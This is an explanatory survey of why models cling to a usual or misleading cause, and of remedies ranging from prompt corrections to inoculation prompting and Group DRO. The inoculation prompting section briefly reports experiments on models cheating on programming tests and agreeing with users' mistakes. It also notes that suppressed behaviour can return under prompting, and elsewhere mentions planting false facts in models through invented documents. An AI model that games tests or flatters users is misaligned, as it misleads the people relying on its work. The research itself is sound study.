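Models have a usual answer for coin flips, although a coin flip has no usual cause to compete with a correction. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that small open models gave to "heads" after text such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All of them favoured heads.

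The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads. This had little effect on models trained only to predict text, which gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% whatever the stated figure. Versions further trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. In a separate family of models, increasing the size from 70 million to 12 billion weights didn't help.

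Listing example flips worked better. As few as three improved the models' estimates considerably, although even 100 didn't make them fully accurate. A Bayesian reasoner treats its starting belief as if it came from earlier flips. If that belief is worth α heads and β tails, then after h heads in n new flips the probability of heads is

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha+h}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

With α = 7 and β = 3, the reasoner initially estimates a 70% chance of heads. Its estimate falls to 45% after ten flips with two heads, or to 25% after a hundred flips with 20 heads. The models changed their estimates in much the same way, except that they gave older flips less weight than newer ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error came from poor starting beliefs, not faulty updating.

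This suggests that showing a model cases where the rarer cause operated could work better than telling it that the cause did. But a model that has learned to continue text can extend a run of tails without concluding anything about the coin. Examples, like most instructions to look again, also did little to help o4-mini count the legs of altered animals.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models update their estimates over a conversation by showing seven instruction-following models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, one coin flip per turn. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Presenting all the flips in a single prompt noticeably changed the smaller models' estimates, so part of their error came from the conversational format.

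Another of their tests checks separately whether a model knows a hidden cause and whether it uses it. The model saw someone's ratings of a series of films and had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict the person's rating of another film. The researchers replaced the titles and genres with neutral labels to keep the model from relying on what it knew about the films.

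Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions didn't improve as much. Telling a model to assume that the viewer belonged to the type it had judged most likely could help, but its predictions still fell short of the Bayesian calculation. Some gap was unavoidable, because the models received only each type's average ratings while the Bayesian calculation used the full range. Still, a model can evidently have the right cause available and use it poorly.

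### Stories that contradict what a model has learned

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a true test of this remedy, because its stories state causes that a model would not predict. In one, a stressful job keeps a woman from sleeping, the lack of sleep makes her happier, and her happiness sharpens her thinking. The correct answer, given the story, is that the job led to her happiness. Researchers who hadn't seen the intended order of causes recovered it from 98 of 100 stories, so the stories were clear enough for people to follow.

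The researchers also built stories from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web. Some stories used sentences written by a language model, and others used sentences from the web pages. A story counted as conflicting if it implied a cause and effect that the tested model rated as unusual. The table shows how often the answers were right.

| Stories | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Read from the model's causal graph |
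|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model to write out the story's whole chain of causes, or causal graph. They then read the answer from this graph without asking the model again. The large improvement shows that the model could recover the causes from the text even when its direct answers contradicted them. Ding and Zhang found a similar gap between what models encoded and what they answered.

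However, the conflicting stories all told events in causal order, so a model could have produced the right graph by listing events in the order they appeared. In other tests, the researchers told stories backwards, from effect to cause, and the graphs were about as accurate as before, so the model wasn't merely copying the order there. But those stories used randomly chosen events, and the researchers didn't test backward stories that deliberately contradicted what the model had learned.

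Some of the answers marked wrong may also be defensible. One chain led from streambank erosion to higher prices. A reader could accept every link and still hesitate to say that erosion causes higher prices, because a real effect can become negligible over several steps.

When the researchers gave the model both its graph and the backwards story, accuracy fell to what it had been without the graph. They suggest that building the graph makes the model work through the whole story, while rereading the story lets it return to its shortcut.

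GPT-4o, the main model in this study, dates from 2024. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) shows that writing out a graph still helps newer models, though on a different task. Each puzzle lists which variables are correlated, and the model must decide whether a causal claim holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

They asked models to fill in a fixed form with the links between variables, including any whose direction the data left open, and then to answer from it. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model accepts most of the true claims and few false ones. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 77.5 to 86.5 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 85.4 to 88.6. Writing the analysis as ordinary prose before answering lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73.0 to 67.6 in a single run.

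The model also relied on the graph it had written. When Sun and colleagues hid the puzzle and replaced the graph with a valid one that implied the opposite answer, the model changed its answer in 90% of cases. But the variables were only letters, so no familiar cause competed with the graph. That may be why the graph normally helped even when the model could still see the puzzle, whereas in the 2024 study, seeing the story again removed that benefit.

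Newer models still seem to have trouble with unexpected causes. *METER* (2026) examined the errors of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B on questions about a given text. On the harder questions, which ask what would follow from a change, the models often chose answers that contradicted the causes described in the text. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) also describes models as often reverting to real-world assumptions, but it cites earlier research for this. Neither paper shows how much smaller the gap between ordinary and conflicting stories would be in a current model.

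### Traces of a withdrawn cause

People also tend to keep relying on a cause after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports of a warehouse fire that first pointed to paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later report said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still referred to the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, a result that psychologists call the continued influence effect. The effect was weaker when the reports supplied another cause, such as arson.

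Even a perfect reasoner would benefit from hearing about the other cause if the correction might be wrong. In the earlier example, the probability of A was 0.94 once the effect had occurred. Suppose a witness, who is ten times more likely to say that A was absent if it's true, says so. The probability of A falls only to about 0.60, because B is rare and something must have caused the effect. If someone also confirms B, the probability of A falls to about 0.15. A user who wants a model to drop the usual cause should therefore name the correct cause as well as deny the usual one.

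In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar traces in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In their example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes this means a board meeting, and the user then explains that the memo is about a failed software release. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

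The researchers gave the models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request did. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in coding tasks as in writing tasks, perhaps because an early assumption about a program affects many of its parts. But coding tasks also had the lowest success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own.

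Explicitly telling the model to discard its earlier interpretation reduced these traces. But the mistaken interpretation in these tasks arose during the conversation, so the traces may have come from the model's earlier answer rather than from its training. When a user corrects the model only after it has named the usual cause, the correction has to overcome both influences.

Adding a belief may be easier for models than giving one up. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changed a premise in short logic problems and asked again whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 66.7% of 30 problems before the change and 46.7% after it. It made no errors when the new premise supported the conclusion, but it struggled when the conclusion lost its support or a new fact defeated it. Results from a small model on 30 problems can't establish a general rule, but the pattern resembles the continued influence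 effect.

A model's activations can also retain traces of earlier parts of a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a conversation about chakras shifted some of a model's internal representations. The researchers then added a final exchange in which the user asked the model to review the conversation and the model criticised its own answers, but this only partly reversed the shift.

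### Whether models accept true corrections more readily than false ones

A model that adopts the correct cause because a user stated it might adopt a wrong one just as easily. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this with four small open models in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues, who gave no reasons, and then answered again.

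In the baseline condition, three colleagues chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six agreed. The table shows how often models switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and from the right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Corrected, mixed colleagues | Corrected, all colleagues right | Misled, mixed colleagues | Misled, all colleagues wrong |
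|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6% | 98.2% | 4.1% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 39.9% | 51.7% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.2% | 5.0% | 10.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 79.6% |
| All four | 32.7% | 51.5% | 15.6% | 62.9% |

Qu et al. emphasise that unanimous wrong colleagues raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 points, while unanimous right ones raised the rate of helpful changes by only 18.8. This comparison exaggerates the asymmetry because the right answer already had the most votes in the baseline condition, which made helpful changes more common and harmful ones rarer there. The questions that models first got wrong were probably also harder. The final rates of 51.5% and 62.9% are much closer together.

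The differences between models matter more for this remedy. Qwen accepted almost every unanimous correction, true or false, so its changes of answer show little sign of independent judgement. A test with only true corrections would have made this look like a success. Gemma rarely changed a wrong answer to the right one, even when all six colleagues gave the right one, so stating the correct cause might seldom help it.

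Giving one colleague a title such as "research director" made the models more likely to change their answers, though agreement among the colleagues had more influence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models less likely to adopt a wrong answer that all the colleagues shared, but it didn't reliably keep them from abandoning right answers in the other conditions. Asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer made them less likely to change their answers, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

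These models are small, and the colleagues gave only answers, without explanations. A user who explains why the usual cause is wrong gives the model something to check. A tester can find out whether the model checked it by including false corrections with equally confident explanations. A model that followed the evidence should accept the true corrections and reject most of the false ones.

### Why the correction ends with the conversation

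A correction in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it affects later answers only while it stays in the model's input. The model adapts to examples such as coin flips in the same temporary way, which researchers call in-context learning. In the single-prompt version of *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues asked each question in a fresh prompt, so the model had only the flips included in that prompt.

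A model loses a correction given in its prompt when a new conversation begins, which is desirable if the correction is a fact about one case. If a doctor tells the model that one patient has flu, the next patient's cough is still most likely to come from a cold, so the model should return to its usual estimate. But the model also loses general corrections that apply to every X-ray, such as that metal tokens are not evidence of pneumonia.

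A developer can repeat a general correction in the system prompt, or have software save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next. The model still has to apply the correction each time, with the same risk of returning to the usual cause. Lin and colleagues add that a summary can present an unresolved guess as a settled fact, so saved notes could also preserve a mistaken attribution. An instruction can have a lasting effect if developers include it during training, as in a technique called inoculation prompting, but that effect comes from changes to the weights.

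## Training a model on explanations of the correct cause

A correction outlasts the conversation only if it changes the model's weights. Developers can attempt this by adding explanations to the training data. An ordinary training example gives only the answer, such as the label "pneumonia" for an X-ray, and doesn't indicate whether the lungs or the metal token justified it. An explanation adds that information, either as marks on the image or in words.

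### Marking the parts that should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a method that uses marks. A person marks the parts of a training input that should not affect the answer, such as the pixels of the token. The loss then gains a penalty on the network's gradients at those parts, the same quantities that the simplest attribution maps show. The penalty favours networks whose answers stay the same when the token gets slightly brighter or darker. The full loss is

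$$L=-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the possible answers and d over the parts of an input, such as pixels. The label y_nk is 1 if k is the right answer for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives that answer. The value x_nd is the brightness of pixel d in example n, and A_nd is 1 if the person marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not. The θ_i are the network's weights, and the last term, a common addition, keeps them small. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

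The penalty uses logarithms because probabilities hardly move once a network is confident. Suppose a network is 98% sure of pneumonia, and brightening one pixel of the token raises the log-odds of pneumonia at a rate of 2 per unit. The probability rises at a rate of only 0.04, and its square is close to zero. The sum of the two log-probabilities changes at a rate of about −1.9, which is squared to give a penalty of 3.7 before multiplying by λ₁.

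Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients at irrelevant parts of the input instead of rewarding them at relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. Developers usually choose a value like λ₁ by trying several and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, but here those data contain the same misleading cue. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are similar in size.

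The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. A small network that read ordinary digits with 96% accuracy reached 99.6% on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. When they marked the squares and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

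The penalty can work even if the training data contain no exceptions. In another experiment, each picture was a grid of 25 coloured pixels, and two rules fitted every example. Pictures in one class had four corners of the same colour and three different colours in the middle of the top row, while pictures in the other class had neither. Without marks, networks learned the corner rule every time. When the corners were marked, they learned the top-row rule instead. This required marking about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked pictures.

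One variant needs no marks from a person. A program trains one network, marks the parts of the input where its gradients were largest, and trains another network with a penalty on those parts. On the digits, a single round restored normal accuracy. But the procedure does not identify which network uses the right rule, so a person still has to choose. In some cases, networks from later rounds began to use the squares again.

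### When a small gradient hides a large effect

A gradient describes the output only very close to a training input, which Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, consider a serious weakness of the method. Suppose the brightness t of the token runs from 0 (no token) to 1 (full brightness), and the token adds this amount to the network's log-odds of pneumonia:

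$$g(t)=4\,(3t^2-2t^3)$$

The slope of the log-odds with respect to the token's brightness t is 24t(1 − t), which is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1. If every training film has either no token or a fully bright one, the penalty is therefore zero. Yet adding a fully bright token raises the log-odds by 4, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 55.

Heo and colleagues prove that in a simple type of regression model, even if the slope along an irrelevant feature is zero at every training example, a larger change in that feature can still shift the output unless the model is strongly smoothed so that its output bends only gradually. Smoothing would flatten the curve above, but it would also limit how sharply the network could respond to the lungs.

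Their alternative is to change the marked parts during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\left\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\right\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and m_n is 1 at the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the change ε affects only the marked pixels, each by at most κ. The second term is the loss under the most harmful permitted change, and α sets its weight. If κ is large enough to erase the token, a network with a low loss must answer correctly with or without the token.

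Finding the most harmful change exactly takes too much computation. One approximation repeatedly adjusts the marked pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Another, which needs less computation, averages the loss over random changes. The table compares worst-group accuracy under these methods on three tasks.

| Training method | Digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
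| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Harmful changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Harmful changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The digit task was harder than the earlier one because the misleading cue filled half of each picture and could be on either side. A search over so many marked pixels is likely to miss some harmful changes. The gradient penalty seems to have weakened the network's response to the digit as well as to the cue. Combining the search with the gradient penalty worked far better than using either alone.

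In the leaf task, networks had to recognise diseased leaves without relying on the background. The test pictures had a uniform background, so any method that made the network rely on the leaf instead would do well.

In the skin-lesion data, about half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch beside them, and no cancers did. An ordinary network could therefore rule out cancer when it found a patch, and it was biased towards predicting cancer when it didn't. The combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but it lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. The average of the two rose only from 67.8% to 70.0%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from a weaker bias towards predicting cancer, and the network became only slightly better at distinguishing cancers from harmless lesions without a patch.

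### Marking the correct cause

All these marks identify the wrong cause. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, mark the correct one instead, because they think it's easier to point to the reason for a label than to list every way a model might go wrong. They also argue that adding a penalty to the loss can stall training, since the penalty and the ordinary loss may pull the weights in opposite directions.

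Training therefore alternates between two stages. In the first, the network trains on the labels as usual. In the second, the program blanks out everything except the marked part of the picture and records the features the network extracts from what is left. It then adjusts one added layer so that the features of the whole picture, after passing through that layer, resemble those of the marked part. The rest of the network stays fixed, so this stage can't undo what the other layers learned from the labels.

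In one experiment, networks learned to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads. The marks showed a corner of the triangle or an arc of the circle. The researchers then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles, which a network can classify only if it has learned the shape. The table gives the average accuracy of 30 networks.

| Training drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two stages |
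|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

The advantage of marking the correct cause over using labels alone shrank from 18.5 points to 7.0 as the number of training drawings grew. When one class was nine times as common as the other, the advantage disappeared with 1,000 drawings.

Tao and Shokri take the gradient penalty's poor results as evidence that it doesn't work well in practice. But this experiment was difficult mainly because data was scarce, and Ross and colleagues designed the penalty for a different problem, a known misleading cue. Tests that keep such a cue in place can also make a good remedy look useless, because a network loses accuracy when it stops using a cue that still predicts the label.

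### Hase and Bansal's counting task

A mark on a film shows only where to look, while a written explanation can also state a rule. Hospital staff could write once that tokens are not evidence of pneumonia, instead of marking thousands of films. The model then has to work out what the rule implies for its answers, which is harder than it may seem.

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) studied this with a task in which they controlled exactly what each explanation contained. Every input is a list of 20 whole numbers. The first, called the index, stands for a hidden set of four numbers, and the second, either 1 or 2, selects a pair from that set. The label depends on which number of the pair occurs more often in the list. For example, index 962 stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second number is 1, the label is positive if the list contains more 80s than 40s.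 If the second number is 2, the label depends on whether 17 or 27 occurs more often.

A full explanation consists of the index and its four numbers. For each new list, a search program finds explanations for other lists in the training data and adds them to the model's input. The model never receives the explanation written for the list it is classifying, because that could give away the label.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 5,000 lists with 500 different indexes. Its accuracy was a little above 60% without explanations and over 98% with them. Training on ten times as many lists without explanations raised accuracy to 87.1%, so explanations can improve accuracy far more than extra examples can.

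The researchers then tested whether an explanation could keep the model from relying on a misleading feature. That feature was the pair that the second number doesn't select, which has no effect on the label but is just as easy to count. In one set of training lists, the two pairs always indicated the same label. In another, they agreed only half the time, as they did in the test lists. The explanations gave either all four numbers or only the two that determined the label.

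| Explanation | Pairs always agree in training | Pairs agree half the time in training |
|---|---|---|
| All four numbers | about 75% | over 99% |
| Only the two causal numbers | about 75% | about 75% |

A model scores 75% if it uses both pairs without distinguishing between them. Hase and Bansal think the model most likely gives the positive label whenever either pair supports it. This rule is always right on the half of the test lists where the pairs agree. On the other half, it always gives the positive label and is right half the time, so its accuracy is

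$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$$

A model that used only the wrong pair would score 50%. After the failed explanations, the model therefore preferred neither the correct cause nor the wrong one.

When the pairs always agree, the loss is the same whichever pair the model counts, so training can't teach the model what the explanation means. This doesn't account for the failure in the bottom right of the table, where counting the two named numbers would have lowered the loss but the model didn't learn to do it. A person would read the two numbers as an instruction to count them, but as Hase and Bansal point out, the model just receives two more numbers at the end of a list of numbers.

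When the explanations were full and the pairs sometimes disagreed, the model learned from the labels how to combine the explanation with the second number in the list. Such explanations are therefore least useful when the frequent cause and the effect always occur together, which is also when a developer needs them most.

The gradient penalty avoids this problem. Ross and colleagues built the meaning of the marks into the loss, so the networks did not have to interpret them. As a result, the penalty made networks switch rules on the coloured grids even though the two rules always agreed.

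### Null results on real text

Hase and Bansal also added explanations to three existing sets of questions. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SemEval and TACRED, the task is to identify how two marked words or names in a sentence are related. A TACRED explanation might be that the words "'s husband" stand between two names. The table shows accuracy after training on each full set.

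| Questions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.06% | 91.41% |
| SemEval | 76.94% | 76.91% |
| TACRED | 88.29% | 88.59% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither were the differences on smaller training sets. By contrast, doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, without any explanations, raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

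These results don't settle whether explanations reduce reliance on a frequent cause. The researchers did not reverse any misleading cue in the test questions, so a model that relied on one could still have scored well. There were also only 203 explanations for SemEval and 169 for TACRED, compared with thousands of training examples.

Hase and Bansal concluded that explanations help a model choose between a correct cause and a misleading feature only if the model already knows how to interpret explanations. They expected language models to learn this from pretraining, and pointed to GPT-3, which could do new tasks from a description in its prompt.

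### Whether language models can now interpret explanations

According to Hase and Bansal, several earlier studies trained models to write explanations as part of their output and found no improvement in task accuracy. In 2023, Josh Magnus Ludan and colleagues planted a misleading cue in the training data, fine-tuned GPT-3 to write an explanation with each answer, and tested it on questions without the cue. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the loss of accuracy by 15.4 points on e-SNLI, but by only 1.2 points on a test of common sense. Larger models benefited more.

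This is encouraging, particularly because e-SNLI is one of the sets on which explanations had made no significant difference. The two experiments used explanations differently, so something other than the model may account for the better result. They also measured different things, and an explanation can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged but still help once a misleading cue stops working.

Slocum and colleagues used invented documents to plant false facts in models, which also suggests that current models can learn from statements as well as from labelled examples. However, a model may learn a statement about the world without applying it when it classifies pictures or reviews. A more direct test would give the model a statement about a pattern in its own training data and see whether this changes what it learns.

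### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting is such a test, although its developers intended it as a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to every training prompt a sentence that describes the shortcut or tells the model to use it. They leave the sentence out after training. They want the model to associate the shortcut with the sentence instead of using the shortcut everywhere.

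In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They chose training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and the others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test set, reviews mentioning ambiance had lower ratings instead, so a model that had learned to associate ambiance with high ratings would do badly.

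One of the six added sentences was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of the six recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Training with even the worst worked substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction when the model was used. Sentences that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

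The prompts also listed the topics of each review, for example "food, service". These concept tags made the misleading pattern easier for the model to learn and gave the added sentence something specific to refer to. Sentences that mentioned the ambiance category worked better than one that referred only to reviews "about ambiance". But when the researchers tied high ratings to food and left the tags out in another version, inoculation prompting still beat every method they compared it with.

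### How the prompt reduces what the model learns

The proposed mechanism is that the sentence makes the pattern unsurprising. If the prompt already leads the model to expect high ratings for ambiance, the model has little error left to learn the association from.

The earlier example of 1,000 X-rays shows how this could work. Suppose a sentence in the prompt makes the network give a 98% probability to whichever answer the token points to. The training updates from the 980 ordinary films and the 20 exceptions then cancel out. In ordinary training, the network reaches this balance only after it has learned to rely on the token. With the sentence in the prompt, it starts at this balance, so training adds no further reliance on the token.

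Wichers and colleagues sketch a more general version. If r is how strongly a model relies on the shortcut, they expect

$$r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}=k\,\big(r^{*}-r_{\text{prompt}}\big)$$

The left side is the change in reliance when the prompt lacks the added sentence. On the right, r* is the reliance that the training data reward, and r_prompt is the untrained model's reliance when the prompt includes the sentence. The factor k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the sentence.

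Suppose reliance starts at 10 on a scale of 100, the data reward a reliance of 90, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises reliance to 90. If the sentence alone raises it to 80, training adds 10, and the model ends at 20 in normal use. If the sentence raises it to 95, training should lower reliance by 5, so the model ends at 5 in normal use. In small tests on GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

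Researchers can also use the equation to choose a sentence without training on every candidate, by checking how strongly each one makes the untrained model use the shortcut. In the restaurant experiment, this strength correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other experiments, about cheating on programming tests, agreeing with users' mistakes and writing abusive replies.

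Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, reached a similar explanation. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. The two features always occurred together in training, as the pairs did in the hardest version of the counting task, but the instruction determined which one the model learned.

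They also tested whether the meaning of the words mattered. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in Spanish after the sentence "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice", then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A sentence with no obvious connection to Spanish worked once the model had learned what it implied. This supports Hase and Bansal's condition, and suggests that some pretrained models now meet it for simple statements in plain language.

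### What remains of the shortcut

Inoculation prompting is more durable than a correction in the prompt because it needs no reminder in later conversations, but it doesn't erase the shortcut. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated restaurant model that ambiance meant higher ratings, it relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues also found that prompts could bring back suppressed behaviour fairly easily, including some that did not ask for it.

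Wording can matter a great deal. In the experiment on users' mistakes, one sentence told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the sentence much less effective. Preliminary results from two of the other experiments suggest that the protection may weaken as training continues. Adding the sentence to data without the unwanted pattern did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks, so a developer who wrongly suspects a shortcut may not do much harm.

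A model that ignored ambiance and a model that had learned to predict lower ratings when ambiance was good would both do well on the reversed test reviews, and the equation allows for such overcorrection. Accuracy on reviews where ambiance had no connection with the rating would distinguish the two.

Both papers tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples. Tan and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues, working at the same time, had some success with a similar method in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers.

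Inoculation prompting names the wrong cause in the training prompt, and the same equation implies that naming the correct cause there could backfire. If a sentence naming the correct cause already makes the model use it, training has less to change, and the model may not use that cause once the sentence is removed. In one of Wichers and colleagues' small tests, a prompt that asked for playful replies also kept the model from learning the intended empathy, apparently because playful replies tend to be empathetic too.

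The model therefore has to find the correct cause from the labels and from what it already knows. It was reasonable to expect this of Llama, which had been trained on a great deal of praise and complaint before it was trained on the experiment's restaurant reviews. A network that can't yet interpret lungs has no such knowledge. A sentence about the token might stop the network from learning the token, but it could still memorise the 20 exceptions.

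## Retraining on cases where the frequent cause and the effect come apart

In the earlier set of 1,000 chest X-rays, only the 20 exceptions show that the diagnosis depends on the lungs rather than the token. Ordinary training gives an exception no more weight than any other X-ray, and a large network can memorise all 20. Developers can give the exceptions more weight, refit part of the network on data in which exceptions are as common as ordinary cases, or generate more exceptions.

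### Weighting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever combination of cue and label, or group, the network handles worst. If group g has n_g training examples, ℓ is the loss on one example and θ stands for the network's weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

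A network that uses only the token had the lowest average loss when it gave the token's answer a probability of 0.98. Its loss on the exceptions was then 3.91, and Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces that loss to 0.693, the same as for a coin toss, and every group then has the same loss. To get the worst group's loss any lower, the network has to use something other than the token, such as the lungs.

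In practice, as Delzer and Bender explain, the program trains on all groups at each step and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. This makes training more stable than using only the worst group. Because networks usually generalise worse from small groups, the program can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of films in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This adds 0.32C for a group of 10 films and 0.05C for a group of 490.

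None of this prevents a network from memorising the exceptions. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that Group DRO alone fails in large networks. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so the worst group's loss no longer indicates a problem. To make memorising harder, they added a stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

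Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Someone has to know what the cue is and record which examples contain it.

### Refitting only the last layer

A classifier's last layer takes a weighted sum of the features from the layer before. If the network already computes good lung features but gives the token features too much weight, a new last layer should be enough to correct the problem. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which relies on this assumption.

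The developer trains a network in the usual way, then discards its last layer and freezes the others. Next, the developer builds a small balanced set by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. The developer then fits a new last layer to this set using logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights. Only the data for refitting the last layer need group labels, and the refitting takes minutes even with over a million pictures.

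The table shows worst-group accuracy on four standard tasks.

| Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences are related | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a religion, race or other identity | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

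On the bird images, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected, because this average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually predicts the correct label.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary training produces the features that DFR needs. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs scored 93.7% on birds against plain grey, almost as high as the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained without any birds against the wrong background, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the photographs but 94% on grey.

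These networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks followed the digit and got every picture in the worst group wrong. With a new last layer, they could still identify the harder image well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the halves didn't match in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer worked for cars and trucks too.

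The cue also affects whether retraining the last layer is "sufficient". When an object's shape and surface texture indicate different classes, a standard ImageNet network's prediction matches the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by fitting a new last layer to pictures with altered textures. Training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. A large part of the preference for texture therefore seems to come from the earlier layers, which DFR does not retrain.

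### Features that respond to both

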